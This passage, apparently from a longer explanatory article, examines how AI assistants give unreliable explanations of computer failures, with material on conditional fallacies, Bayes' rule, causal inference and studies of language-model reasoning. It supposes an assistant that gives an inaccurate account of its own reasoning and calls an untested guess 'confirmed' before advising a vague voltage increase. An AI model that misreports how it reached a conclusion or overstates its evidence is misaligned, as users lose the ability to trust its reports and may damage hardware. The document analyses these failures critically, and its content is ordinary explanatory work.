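# Unreliable explanations of technical failures from AI assistants, and how to check them

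## What does an explanation of a technical failure claim, and how can it go wrong?

When a computer crashes or an online service goes down, someone has to find out why. Engineers call this troubleshooting, or root cause analysis when they trace the failure back to the fault that started it. Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for part of this work. These assistants run on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to write fluent answers to questions. The user describes the problem and may paste in an error message, and the assistant names a cause and a remedy.

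A paragraph explaining a technical failure can have all its facts right and still give no good reason to believe its conclusion. Understanding how this happens requires a few terms, most from engineering and some from logic.

### Symptoms, faults and triggers

A symptom is what people observe going wrong, such as a crash or an error message. A fault is the defect or wrong setting that produces the symptom. In a household example from NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), the lights go off because a fuse blew, and the fuse blew because a wire shorted. The symptom is the lights going off, and the fault is the shorted wire. If someone replaces the fuse without fixing the wire, the new fuse will probably blow soon too.

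A trigger is the event or load that exposes an existing fault. If the wire shorts only when somebody moves the lamp, moving the lamp is the trigger, and a ban on moving lamps would stop the blackouts without repairing the wire. A root cause is the originating fault behind a chain of effects. How far back the chain goes depends on who is investigating. NASA traces the blown fuse past the wire to an inadequate maintenance budget, because it wants to prevent similar failures elsewhere, while the owner of a home computer usually stops at a part or a setting. Damp in the wall might be a contributing factor. In NASA's sense, that means it may have helped cause the failure, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

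Google's engineers distinguish triggers from root causes in postmortems, the reports they write after an outage. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* ranks each separately, using thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017. The most common triggers were releases of new program versions (37 percent) and configuration changes (31 percent). The most common root causes were software (about 41 percent) and failures in the development process (20 percent). In Google's fictional *Example Postmortem*, a search service for Shakespeare's works collapses when news of a lost sonnet brings a rush of visitors. The rush is the trigger. The root causes include a defect that leaked computing resources whenever someone searched for a word missing from the collection. The defect had existed before the rush, but the leaks had been too infrequent for anyone to notice.

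*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes a fault as dormant until some input or condition activates it. The fault then corrupts part of the system's internal state, and the corruption may or may not reach the user. Some faults become active only under rare combinations of conditions, or when the load on the system passes a certain level. These faults produce intermittent failures, which appear in some runs and not in others under seemingly equal conditions. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording is exact, because a person can see that a wire is frayed but has to judge or suppose that it put out the lights.

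"The lights went out because the wire shorted" claims that the wire shorted and that the short put out the lights. It also implies that mending the wire will bring them back. An electrician could find a real short and still be wrong about the lights if the whole street lost power in the same minute. Calling the short "the" cause adds the claim that nothing else was needed. But Avižienis and colleagues note that computer system failures often turn out to come from several faults present at once.

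### Conditionals and their converses

A conditional is a statement of the form "if P, then Q", such as "if the power is out, the screen is dark". Swapping the two parts gives its converse, "if the screen is dark, the power is out". The converse does not follow from the original, since somebody may have switched the screen off. The contrapositive swaps the parts and negates both, giving "if the screen is not dark, the power is not out". This does follow from the original.

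The difference matters for diagnosis because most knowledge about machines, whether from manuals or experience, is about which symptoms a fault causes. A person with a broken machine starts with the symptom, which nearly always has several possible causes. Working out how much the symptom raises the probability of one particular fault takes information that the conditional does not contain.

### Observed, inferred, tested

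Statements in an explanation also differ in how people arrived at them. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes the usual order of work, in which engineers gather observations, propose causes that would explain them, and then test those proposals. They can test a proposed cause by looking for more evidence for or against it, or by changing the system in a controlled way and observing the result.

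An observed statement reports what somebody saw or measured. An inferred statement proposes something that would explain what they saw. A tested statement is an inference that somebody has checked in a way that could have disproved it, and whose result they have seen. In one of Google's examples, an application cannot reach its database. The statement that the requests fail is an observation, and the statement that the database is refusing connections is an inference. An engineer can test the inference by connecting to the database with the application's own credentials. If the connection succeeds, the inference was wrong.

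Testing does not always establish the cause of a failure with certainty. Google's engineers write that in live systems they can often find only probable causes, partly because several factors may together cause a failure that none would cause alone. When the data needed to settle the matter are missing, NASA allows analysts to call a cause "probable" if there is more evidence for it than against it. Every diagnosis begins as an inference, and an explanation can acceptably rest on one, but it misleads readers if it presents the inference as a test result.

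### A computer that crashes in games

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a desktop computer uses the BIOS, its built-in setup menu, to turn on an overclocking profile, a set of faster-than-standard memory settings supplied by the memory's maker. The computer crashes in about one gaming session in ten, but never during web browsing. A short memory test finds no errors. The owner describes this to an AI assistant, which replies: "Your memory is marginally stable. Unstable memory crashes games, so the crashes confirm it. It passed the memory test because marginal memory passes short tests. Raise the voltage."

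"Marginally stable" means working, but so close to a limit that small changes in conditions cause failures. The reply sounds like what a friend who builds computers might say, and much of it is close to the truth. The owner observed the crashes, the lack of crashes while browsing, and the clean test. Everything the assistant added about this machine is inference that nobody has tested.

The sentence about games gets a true rule backwards. Unstable memory will sometimes make games crash, but it doesn't follow that memory is unstable whenever games crash. RAD Game Tools, which makes data-compression software for games, describes its investigation of a wave of game crashes in *Intel Processor Instability Causing Oodle Decompression Failures*. The fault lay in certain Intel processors, yet some of the crashes came with a message that the computer was out of video memory. The company also warned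 that unstable memory profiles can cause similar symptoms. A game crash could therefore come from bad memory, a bad processor, a failing power supply or a bug in the graphics driver.

The word "confirm" is also wrong because it implies that the diagnosis was tested, but nobody has changed the memory's settings and watched what happened. The crashes the owner asked about prompted the guess, so they cannot also serve as the check on it. Even calling the diagnosis "probable", NASA's weaker term, would require weighing the evidence for and against it, which the assistant did not do.

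The assistant would presumably have counted errors in the memory test as evidence for its diagnosis. The test found none, and the assistant explained that away, so neither result would have counted against the diagnosis. This is hard to spot because the excuse is partly sound. According to MemTest86's *Troubleshooting Memory Errors*, a guide to a widely used memory test, the program's first pass is shorter than the later ones, and weak memory cells may fail only in specific circumstances, so one clean pass does not rule out a memory fault. But the assistant did not name a longer test that marginal memory would fail, or any other result that would count against the diagnosis. It could have said that if the crashes continue at the same rate with the profile switched off, the profile is not to blame. That would have given the owner a way to find out if the diagnosis was wrong.

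The diagnosis may well be true even though the argument for it is bad, so the owner would be wrong to reject it for that reason alone. There are decent reasons to suspect the memory profile. Intel's *Redefine Gaming Performance* promotes these profiles, but it describes them as overclocking and warns in small print that altering speed or voltage may make a system less stable. In a similar case, *Memory Instability Under Stress Due to Memory Frequency Incompatibility*, by superfoodkale, describes a desktop that crashed only under heavy memory use. The writer lowered the memory speed from 6400 to 6000 million transfers per second, repeated the work that had caused the crashes, and saw no more of them. The account is anonymous and undated, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but the writer did at least test the suspected setting.

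### Bad reasoning and invented facts

People often use "hallucination" for anything an AI system gets wrong, but it fits invented facts best. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the *New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. In the desktop case, the assistant would be inventing a fact if it said that the motherboard's manual rules out this memory profile when the manual has no such line. The owner could catch that by opening the manual. Looking things up is less help with "the crashes confirm it", because the crashes are real and unstable memory does crash games. The error is in the inference from the crashes to unstable memory, and the owner could catch it by asking whether that inference follows. An answer can contain both kinds of error.

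A model's inaccurate account of its own reasoning is a different problem. Suppose the owner asks the assistant how it reached its diagnosis, and it answers that it first ruled out the graphics driver and the power supply. That answer is a claim about the computation that produced the diagnosis. It could be false even if the diagnosis were correct and well argued, and the owner cannot check it by reading, because the computation does not appear in the text. A reader can still judge whether the crashes support the diagnosis, because the explanation's logic is in the text. That judgment does not depend on who or what wrote the explanation, and it requires no knowledge of how language models work internally.

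### What acting on a bad explanation can cost

An owner who believes the reply may skip checking the voltage and buy new memory, which has become expensive. Warwick (2026), in *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*, put the price of a common 32-gigabyte set at $449.97 in October. If the fault is in the power supply, the computer will still crash in games with the new memory.

The assistant's own remedy, "raise the voltage", costs nothing at first but carries a risk. It doesn't specify which voltage, and a computer has several. MemTest86's list of possible fixes for memory errors includes raising the memory's voltage and *lowering* the processor's, with a warning that too much voltage may damage components. The same list includes switching off the overclocking profile, which is free and easy to undo. Intel says that running its processors outside their specifications may void the warranty.

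In 2023, some of AMD's Ryzen 7000 processors burned out and damaged their sockets. Bonshor (2023), in *AMD Issues Second Statement on Ryzen 7000 Burnout Issues*, explains that turning on a memory profile could push one of the processor's voltages above what AMD considered safe, and that AMD treated this as part of the cause. AnandTech reported that AMD's fix included capping that voltage at 1.3 volts.

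Meanwhile the real fault remains and may get worse. Intel eventually traced the processor failures that RAD Game Tools had noticed to a timing circuit. According to Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, this circuit is especially prone to aging under high voltage and heat. Anyone who spent those months adjusting memory gave the processor more time to age. Some of Intel's early troubleshooting steps, which RAD Game Tools passed on, involved raising the processor's voltage little by little until the crashes stopped. This does not show that such small increases did harm, but a remedy can stop a symptom while making the underlying fault worse.

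In unverified comments under Hannaford's post, two owners describe the wasted effort. One had a faulty processor, but it passed stress tests, as did the memory, and the owner went on to reinstall the operating system and try a new drive. This owner also damaged the motherboard in the process, and later returned another board to the shop with two drives full of work still attached. The other owner had crashes that looked like memory corruption, even though the overclocking profile was off and the memory had passed four rounds of testing. It took this owner about 50 hours to trace the crashes to two bad processor cores.

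## Why does a true rule give a false diagnosis when it is read backwards?

The assistant's diagnosis of the crashing computer rests on one rule, "if the memory is unstable, the computer crashes in games". Real memory faults don't always follow this rule, but if we assume they do, logic alone determines what the owner can conclude from it.

### Four inferences from one rule

A conditional by itself gives no verdict on any particular computer. Somebody has to add a fact about that computer. The fact can affirm or deny either the "if" part, which logicians call the antecedent, or the "then" part, which they call the consequent. That makes four possible arguments:

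| Name | Added fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus ponens | The memory is unstable. | The computer crashes in games. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The computer does not crash in games. | The memory is not unstable. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The computer crashes in games. | The memory is unstable. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | The memory is not unstable. | The computer does not crash in games. | No |

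An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true, so one counterexample proves it invalid. A second computer might have stable memory but a failing power supply that cuts out when a game makes the graphics card draw a lot of power. The rule still holds for this computer, because it covers only computers with unstable memory. The computer crashes in games but its memory is stable, so affirming the consequent leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Denying the antecedent fails too, because the computer crashes even though its memory is stable.

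No such case exists against modus ponens or modus tollens, because it would require a computer that has unstable memory but doesn't crash in games, which the rule excludes.

The assistant affirmed the consequent when it wrote "the crashes confirm it". In effect, it used the converse, "if the computer crashes in games, the memory is unstable", which nobody had established. Denying the antecedent tends to happen later, during the repair, when the owner fits new memory, knows that it is stable, and concludes that the crashes are over. Neither error reverses cause and effect, which is a separate mistake. The assistant still treats unstable memory as the cause of the crashes rather than their result.

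### "If", "only if", necessary and sufficient

P is sufficient for Q if P guarantees Q, and Q is necessary for P if P never occurs without Q. "If P, then Q" means both, and so does "P only if Q", though the wording can sound odd, as in "the memory is unstable only if the computer crashes in games". Moving "only if" to the other half gives the converse, "the computer crashes in games only if the memory is unstable". "If and only if" combines the rule with its converse, which makes all four inferences valid.

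Few explanations of a crash contain the words "only if". Writers usually reverse a rule by using a vaguer phrase, such as "a classic sign of". "Crashes in games are a classic sign of unstable memory" can mean that unstable memory usually leads to such crashes, or that most such crashes come from unstable memory. A writer can have good evidence for the first meaning and then draw a conclusion that needs the second. "Consistent with" can lead to the same mistake, because crashes that are consistent with unstable memory are just as consistent with a failing power supply.

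Some rules do run from symptom to fault. Many motherboards have a light that comes on when the memory fails its check at startup. The owner can infer the failed check from the light by modus ponens because the maker designed the light to indicate only that, whereas a game crash isn't designed to indicate any particular fault.

### The same mistake with probabilities

A computer with unstable memory can run games all evening without crashing, so the real rule describes what usually happens. Everyday conditionals may work this way too. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) describes a hypothesis from psychology that people accept "if A, then B" mainly when B is probable given A. Reading a rule backwards confuses the probability of the crashes given bad memory with the probability of bad memory given the crashes, and the two can be very different.

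Suppose that 10 percent of computers like the owner's have unstable memory. Of those, 90 percent show this crash pattern, and 30 percent of the others show it too, for other reasons. These figures are invented for the example. Out of 1,000 such computers, 100 have unstable memory, and 90 of them crash this way. Of the 900 with sound memory, 270 also crash this way. So 90 of the 360 crashing computers, or 25 percent, have unstable memory.

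Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. With M for unstable memory and C for the crash pattern, and a vertical bar for "given", it runs:

P(M | C) = P(C | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M)]

= (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 0.25

The crashes raise the probability of unstable memory from 10 percent to 25 percent. But an owner who hears that unstable memory crashes games nine times in ten, and so becomes 90 percent sure that the memory is unstable, is far too confident, because three in four computers that crash this way have stable memory.

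The same 1,000 computers show how often each of the four inferences is right when the rule has exceptions. Modus ponens is right for 90 percent of the computers with unstable memory. Modus tollens is right for about 98 percent of the computers that don't show the crash pattern, since 630 of those 640 have sound memory. Denying the antecedent is right for 70 percent of the computers with sound memory, and affirming the consequent is right for only 25 percent of those that show the crash pattern. The ranking could change with other starting figures, which is why an invalid inference sometimes looks reliable to a person who has been lucky with it.

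An observation's likelihood ratio determines how much it should change the owner's estimate that a fault is present. The ratio is the probability of the observation if the fault is present, divided by its probability if the fault is absent. For the crash pattern, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds of unstable memory start at 1 to 9, so they become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 percent, as before.

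A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however probable the observation is. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* uses an example from earlier research: "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The TV will very probably be working, but it would be just as likely to work if Mark were barefoot, so a working TV is no evidence that he is wearing socks. The owner's remark that the computer never crashes during web browsing has a similar weakness. Games load the processor, graphics card and power supply as well as the memory, so a fault in any of them could leave web browsing unaffected.

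To raise the ratio, the owner needs an observation that is common with unstable memory and rare without it, such as errors in a long memory test. Suppose the test finds errors in 60 percent of computers with unstable memory and in 2 percent of the rest. The ratio is 30, so errors would raise the odds from 1:3 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 percent. A clean result would have a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41, and would lower the probability from 25 percent to about 12 percent. Multiplying ratios this way assumes that the test result doesn't depend on the crash pattern among computers whose memory is in the same state. A bad processor that caused both the crashes and the memory errors would break that assumption.

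### When reasoning from effect to cause is sound

Diagnosis always works back from effect to cause, and there is a legitimate way to do this, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. A person lists the causes that could have produced the evidence, compares how well each one accounts for it, and provisionally accepts the best one. "Unstable memory would explain these crashes" is a reasonable first step, but it becomes an argument for unstable memory only when someone has also considered what else would explain them.

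The comparison has to include how common each fault is. In the example, 270 computers with sound memory show the crash pattern. Here is one way, again with invented figures and one fault per computer, in which that could come about:

| Fault | Computers that have it | Share of these with the crash pattern | Computers with the fault and the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics driver bug | 250 | 60% | 150 |
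| Unstable memory | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Failing power supply | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Bad processor | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| None of these | 500 | 0% | 0 |

No fault in the table predicts the crashes better than unstable memory, but a driver bug is a more likely cause because many more computers have one. Even so, driver bugs account for only 150 of the 360 crashing computers, about 42 percent, so the best explanation is still more likely to be false than true. It would be sensible to check the driver first, especially since updating it is free, but a driver bug isn't likely enough to tell the owner that the cause has been found.

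Some evidence links neglecting rival explanations to wrong diagnoses. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models on diagnosing failures in cloud software. A stronger model, GPT-5, then labelled the reasoning errors in 3,073 of the write-ups. When a model had fixed early on one hypothesis and neglected the alternatives, its rate of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower than when it had not. This is only an association, and a failure that is hard to diagnose might cause both the fixation and the wrong answer.

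Another defence of the backward reading comes from ordinary speech. Most people who are told "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" understand that they won't get the money if they don't mow it. Linguists call this strengthening of "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happens. In one item, participants read that the lawn had not been mowed and that Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and then had to say whether Paul got the money. Across such items, 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish gave the strengthened answer, "no", more than 88 percent of the time.

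If we take "if" literally, that answer denies the antecedent. But calling it a mistake would be pedantic, since Mary presumably meant to name the only way to earn the money. People also don't read "if" as "if and only if" when that makes no sense. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" doesn't suggest that there's no pizza if you aren't hungry.

Someone who hears the assistant's rule as "games crash if and only if the memory is unstable" therefore reasons validly, but from a false premise. Games also crash for other reasons, such as the faulty Intel processors that RAD Game Tools investigated. Reading "if" as "if and only if" works well for promises like Mary's, because she decides what Paul gets paid for and hearers can expect her to mention every condition that matters. It works badly for faults, because someone who writes that unstable memory crashes games isn't undertaking to list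 everything that crashes them.

### What language models do with conditionals

People also make the error of reading rules backwards. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) generated 24,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion follows from two statements, using everyday content such as Jane watching a show and John reading a book. They tested language models on the questions and collected 710 answers from people. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the four conditional inferences. For affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, the right answer is that the conclusion does not follow.

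| | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.1 | 62.8 | 22.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.3 | 51.5 | 66.1 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 91.9 | 99.1 | 63.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 77.5 | 100 | 100 |

People accepted the backward reading more than three-quarters of the time. The rows are not strictly comparable because the Llama figures are the average probability the model gave to the right answer, while the Gemini and o1 figures come from their actual answers to a random sample of 2,000 questions. All three are old models, from 2024. In the sample, o1 never committed either fallacy. It did worst on modus tollens, where it often rejected a valid conclusion.

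In April 2026, Gu and Chen ran a stricter test, reported in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 base questions, 50 of them on conditional fallacies, and reworded each one four times. One base question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", says that it is raining, and asks about the ground. One rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer stays the same. A model passed a base question only if it answered all five versions correctly.

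Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and three older models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3 percent of the families. It got both the base question and its contrapositive version right in 72.4 percent of cases. With its reasoning setting on high, which made it work through each problem before answering, it scored 94.5 percent on contrapositives and passed 85.4 percent of the families. o4-mini, which was built for reasoning, passed 96.9 percent of the families.

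On the conditional fallacies, GPT-5.4 passed 84 percent of the families without reasoning and 98 percent with it. But reasoning lowered its pass rate on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 percent to 20 percent, because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. A model that avoids invalid inferences can start rejecting valid ones too, as o1 did with modus tollens. In a diagnosis, it might fail to rule out a part that a test had cleared.

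Small recent models also do well on short items. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B on the four conditional inferences with reasoning switched off, and the two averaged between 97 and 99 percent. In a harder task, the models had to follow a chain of rules about invented categories, and some of the wrong answers came from reading a rule backwards. Gemma scored 98.9 percent and Qwen 73.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. Qwen had scored 99.8 percent on an earlier version of that task, but it could find the answer there just by checking whether the category in the question appeared anywhere in the rules, which is a reason to treat near-perfect scores on logic tests with some suspicion.

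Models also differ in whether they read "if" as "only if". Morosi and colleagues gave their lawn and pizza items to 25 models in October and November 2025. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the literal meaning. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4o-mini, treated nearly every "if" as "if and only if". In the study's scoring, the human reading is correct, so Llama 3.3 scored 97 percent on items like the lawn and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 percent. For diagnosis, the ranking should probably be reversed, because a literal reader of "if the memory is unstable, games crash" has no grounds to conclude from the crashes that the memory is unstable.

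Later reasoning models also seem to be literal readers, sometimes absurdly so. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found four of them near-perfect on inferences that both logicians and ordinary people accept, such as modus ponens and modus tollens. The same models nearly always accepted arguments like "2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid in classical logic but which hardly anyone would accept in conversation. Ozeki and colleagues did not test the two fallacies.

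On short textbook questions, then, a recent model that reasons before answering will seldom affirm the consequent. There is little reason to expect the stronger models released since these tests to do worse. But the tests differ from a real diagnosis because they state the rule and ask whether the conclusion follows. When a computer's owner asks what went wrong, the model supplies the rule itself, often only implied by a phrase like "classic sign", and nobody asks whether the diagnosis follows from it.

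There is less evidence from longer text. Riddell and colleagues list 16 kinds of reasoning error in the models' cloud diagnoses, including formal fallacies, the class that contains affirming the consequent. Formal fallacies were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen 3 models, but all of these models are old or small. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) translated each step of models' written reasoning into formal logic and had a theorem prover check it. On one set of deduction problems, Gemini 2.5 gave the right final answer 99 percent of the time, but 64 percent of its steps failed the check. GPT-5-nano got every answer right, with 11 percent of its steps unverified. An unverified step may still be valid, because the translation may have been wrong or the prover may have been unable to decide. Even so, a right answer is weak evidence that the written reasoning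 is valid.

More capable models may also make more human-like errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* reports tests of 38 models on 383 problems based on a psychological theory of human fallacies. The more capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the mistakes that the theory predicts for people. The correlation was modest, at 0.36. If this pattern holds for diagnoses, a strong model's errors will tend to be ones that a human reader finds natural.

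The backward reading now plausibly survives mainly in long free text, but nobody has measured this directly in current models. Asking the assistant to check its own answer for fallacies is an obvious but imperfect remedy. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked nine models whether sentences contained a logical fallacy, and the reasoning models often overanalysed and reported fallacies in sentences that had none. Those models are also old, and they were better at naming the type of a fallacy than at deciding whether a sentence contained one.

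## When do "because" and "caused by" say more than the evidence shows?

English speakers use "because" for two different relations, so the backward reading is often hard to notice in ordinary explanations of a crash. "The game crashed because the memory failed" gives a cause of the crash. In "The memory must be failing, because the game crashed", the "because" is evidential, meaning that the crash is a reason to believe the memory is failing, not the cause of the failure.

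Sweetser (1990), in *Conjunction, coordination, and subordination*, assigns one use of "because" to a "content" domain of events in the world and the other to an "epistemic" domain of what a speaker knows or concludes. She adds a conversational domain, as in "Are you busy, because I need help with my computer", where the speaker explains why they are asking.

"Because" can introduce either a cause or the evidence for a guess. In a diagnosis, the evidence is usually an effect of the fault, so the same two facts can appear in both kinds of sentence, but in opposite places. In "the memory must be failing, because the game crashed", "must be" and the comma show that the crash is evidence. Without them, the sentence becomes "the memory is failing because the game crashed", which means that the crash broke the memory. That is almost certainly false, and it sounds odd enough that a writer may change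 it to "the game crashed because the memory is failing". This version sounds fine, but it presents the guess as a known cause. It also gives no evidence for the guess, since the crash, which was the only evidence, is now what the guess explains.

A reader can test a doubtful "because" by replacing it with "and my reason for thinking so is that". If the sentence still says what the writer meant, the "because" introduced evidence for the claim, and the writer has not yet named a cause.

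### Naming the wrong thing as the cause

Even when "because" is meant to introduce a cause, the explanation can name the wrong thing, and sometimes it only restates the symptom. For example, if "unstable" just means that the system crashes, then "The game crashes because the system is unstable" gives the crashes as their own cause. A more informative explanation would name a part and a condition, such as memory that returns wrong values above a certain speed.

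It is also easy to blame the component that reports an error. A message that the graphics driver has stopped responding may be due to a bug in the driver, but the driver will also stop responding if the graphics card briefly loses power. Similarly, RAD Game Tools traced misleading "out of video memory" messages to faulty Intel processors.

When two problems turn up together, an assistant can mistake the effect for the cause. Suppose a user finds damaged game files after a crash, and the assistant says the damage caused the crash. It may be right, but a crash can also damage files if the computer shuts off suddenly while writing to its drive. If the files were intact just before the first crash, their damage can't have caused it.

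Another mistake is to call a trigger the root cause. If a game starts crashing on the day of an update that makes it use more memory, undoing the update may stop the crashes, but any fault in the memory will remain and could crash other demanding games.

Some failures need two things at once. If the computer crashes only when the memory profile is on and the room is hot, then "the profile caused the crashes" is as true as "the heat caused the crashes". Calling either one "the cause" leaves out the other. An owner who is told only about the profile may never learn that better cooling would also have stopped the crashes.

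Psychologists study how people learn such combinations with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when someone places the right object or combination of objects on it. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier experiments found that agents (language models that work in steps and use tools) reliably learned rules in which any one of several objects was enough, but failed on rules that required a combination. Adults have a similar bias, though *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) points out that the adults in earlier studies could only watch the machine, not choose what to try.

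Finally, people blame an event because it came before the failure. A computer's owner plugs in a new headset on Monday, the crashes start on Tuesday, and the owner blames the headset. Most computers go through several changes a week, so there is nearly always an earlier event to blame.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency with two short stories. In one, an office worker notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, and the next day fails to get a promotion. In the other, the owners of three building firms stay at the same bed and breakfast with their families, and later all three firms raise their prices. Ninety-one people and nine models rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain". The average was 4.34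 for the people and 5.37 for the models. GPT-5.2 gave 6.24, compared with 4.44 for the much older GPT-3.5.

GPT-5.2 did take the evidence into account. Its average rating fell to 2.55 when Mai and colleagues changed the stories so that the promotion and pricing decisions came before the emails and the visits. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered their ratings, but the ratings stayed 11 percent above the human average.

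Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as a sign of seeing a pattern that isn't there. That is debatable in the story about the builders, because rivals who meet and then all raise their prices would interest any competition regulator. The comparison with people is more convincing, because people read the same stories and were much less sure.

The order in which the owner mentions events may also matter. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models are badly suited to finding causes because they predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model relates each event only to its direct causes. In their example, rain wets the ground and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us further predict how people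 walk, but a language model still takes the word "rained" into account.

This argument does not fully support the claim in the paper's title, because a model could take a word into account and correctly give it no weight. The paper's experiments are better evidence. In them, word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two things in a text all affected models' causal judgments.

### What a causal claim says about changing things

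The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both explain causation in terms of intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing while holding other things fixed. On this view, A causes B if intervening on A would change B or its probability. The things held fixed don't include the steps by which A affects B. If the memory profile crashes games by heating the memory, an experimenter who held the memory's temperature constant would wrongly conclude that the profile was harmless.

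Pearl's notation separates what people observe from what they would get by intervening. P(crash | profile on) is the crash rate in sessions where the profile happened to be on. P(crash | do(profile on)) is the crash rate if somebody set it on regardless of anything else. "The profile causes crashes" claims that

P(crash | do(profile on)) > P(crash | do(profile off)).

This definition rules out several of the mistakes above. Hiding the driver's error message or unplugging an unrelated headset would not stop the crashes, so neither counts as a cause. "The system is unstable" doesn't name anything that the owner could change separately from the crashes. But the definition doesn't identify a root cause. The hot room and the game update both count as causes, because changing either one would affect the crashes. To call something the root cause, a person also has to know how the causes are related.

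Pearl also distinguishes three levels of causal question, which he calls rungs. They are association, intervention and counterfactual reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. For the desktop computer, they would be:

- **Association:** Does the computer crash more often in sessions with the profile on?
- **Intervention:** Would it crash less often if the owner turned the profile off?
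- **Counterfactual:** Would last night's crash have happened if the profile had been off?

"The game crashed last night because of the profile" means that the game would not have crashed with the profile off. This counterfactual claim is the hardest kind of causal claim to check, because nobody can replay last night. Suppose careful tests show 10 crashes per 100 sessions with the profile on and 4 per 100 with it off. The profile makes crashes more frequent, but if it never prevents a crash, about 4 of the 10 would have happened anyway. Blaming the profile for a given crash would then be right only about 60 percent of the time.

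### Comparing failure rates

The simplest measure of association is the contingency, often written ΔP. It is the failure rate with the suspected cause minus the failure rate without it:

ΔP = P(crash | profile on) − P(crash | profile off)

If the computer crashes in 3 of 30 sessions with the profile on and in 3 of 30 with it off, ΔP is 0.1 − 0.1, or zero. An owner who recorded only the sessions with the profile on would see three crashes, all after turning it on, and might well blame the profile without knowing that the computer crashes just as often when it's off.

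A difference above zero may be due to chance. A computer that crashes in one session in ten, regardless of its settings, will crash six or more times in 30 sessions about 7 percent of the time. Running more sessions makes such a misleading result less likely, but it doesn't rule out a confounder, which is something that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome.

Suppose the owner usually turns the profile on for demanding games and leaves it off for light ones. In this invented record of 200 sessions, the kind of game is a confounder:

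| | Profile on | Profile off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demanding games | 16 crashes in 80 sessions (20%) | 4 crashes in 20 sessions (20%) |
| Light games | 1 crash in 20 sessions (5%) | 4 crashes in 80 sessions (5%) |
| All games | 17 crashes in 100 sessions (17%) | 8 crashes in 100 sessions (8%) |

Across all games, ΔP is 0.09 and the crash rate looks twice as high with the profile on, but within each kind of game ΔP is zero. The profile seems harmful only because the owner uses it for the games that crash most.

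If the kind of game is the only confounder, the owner can correct for it by weighting each kind's crash rate by its share of all sessions, which is one half. The crash rate with the profile on becomes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%, or 12.5 percent, and the rate with it off is also 12.5 percent. This correction is possible only if the owner thought of the confounder and recorded it. If the owner had tossed a coin before each session to decide the setting, neither the kind of game nor any factor the owner overlooked could have influenced it.

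A confounder can even reverse the result. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen when the patients who take the drug are mostly from the age group that recovers more often anyway. A confounder can also hide a real effect, so a ΔP of zero doesn't prove that the profile is harmless.

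Incomplete records cause a different problem. If the owner writes down a session only when the profile was on or the game crashed, every recorded session with the profile off will be a crash, so the profile will look very effective at preventing crashes.

### Language models and zero contingency

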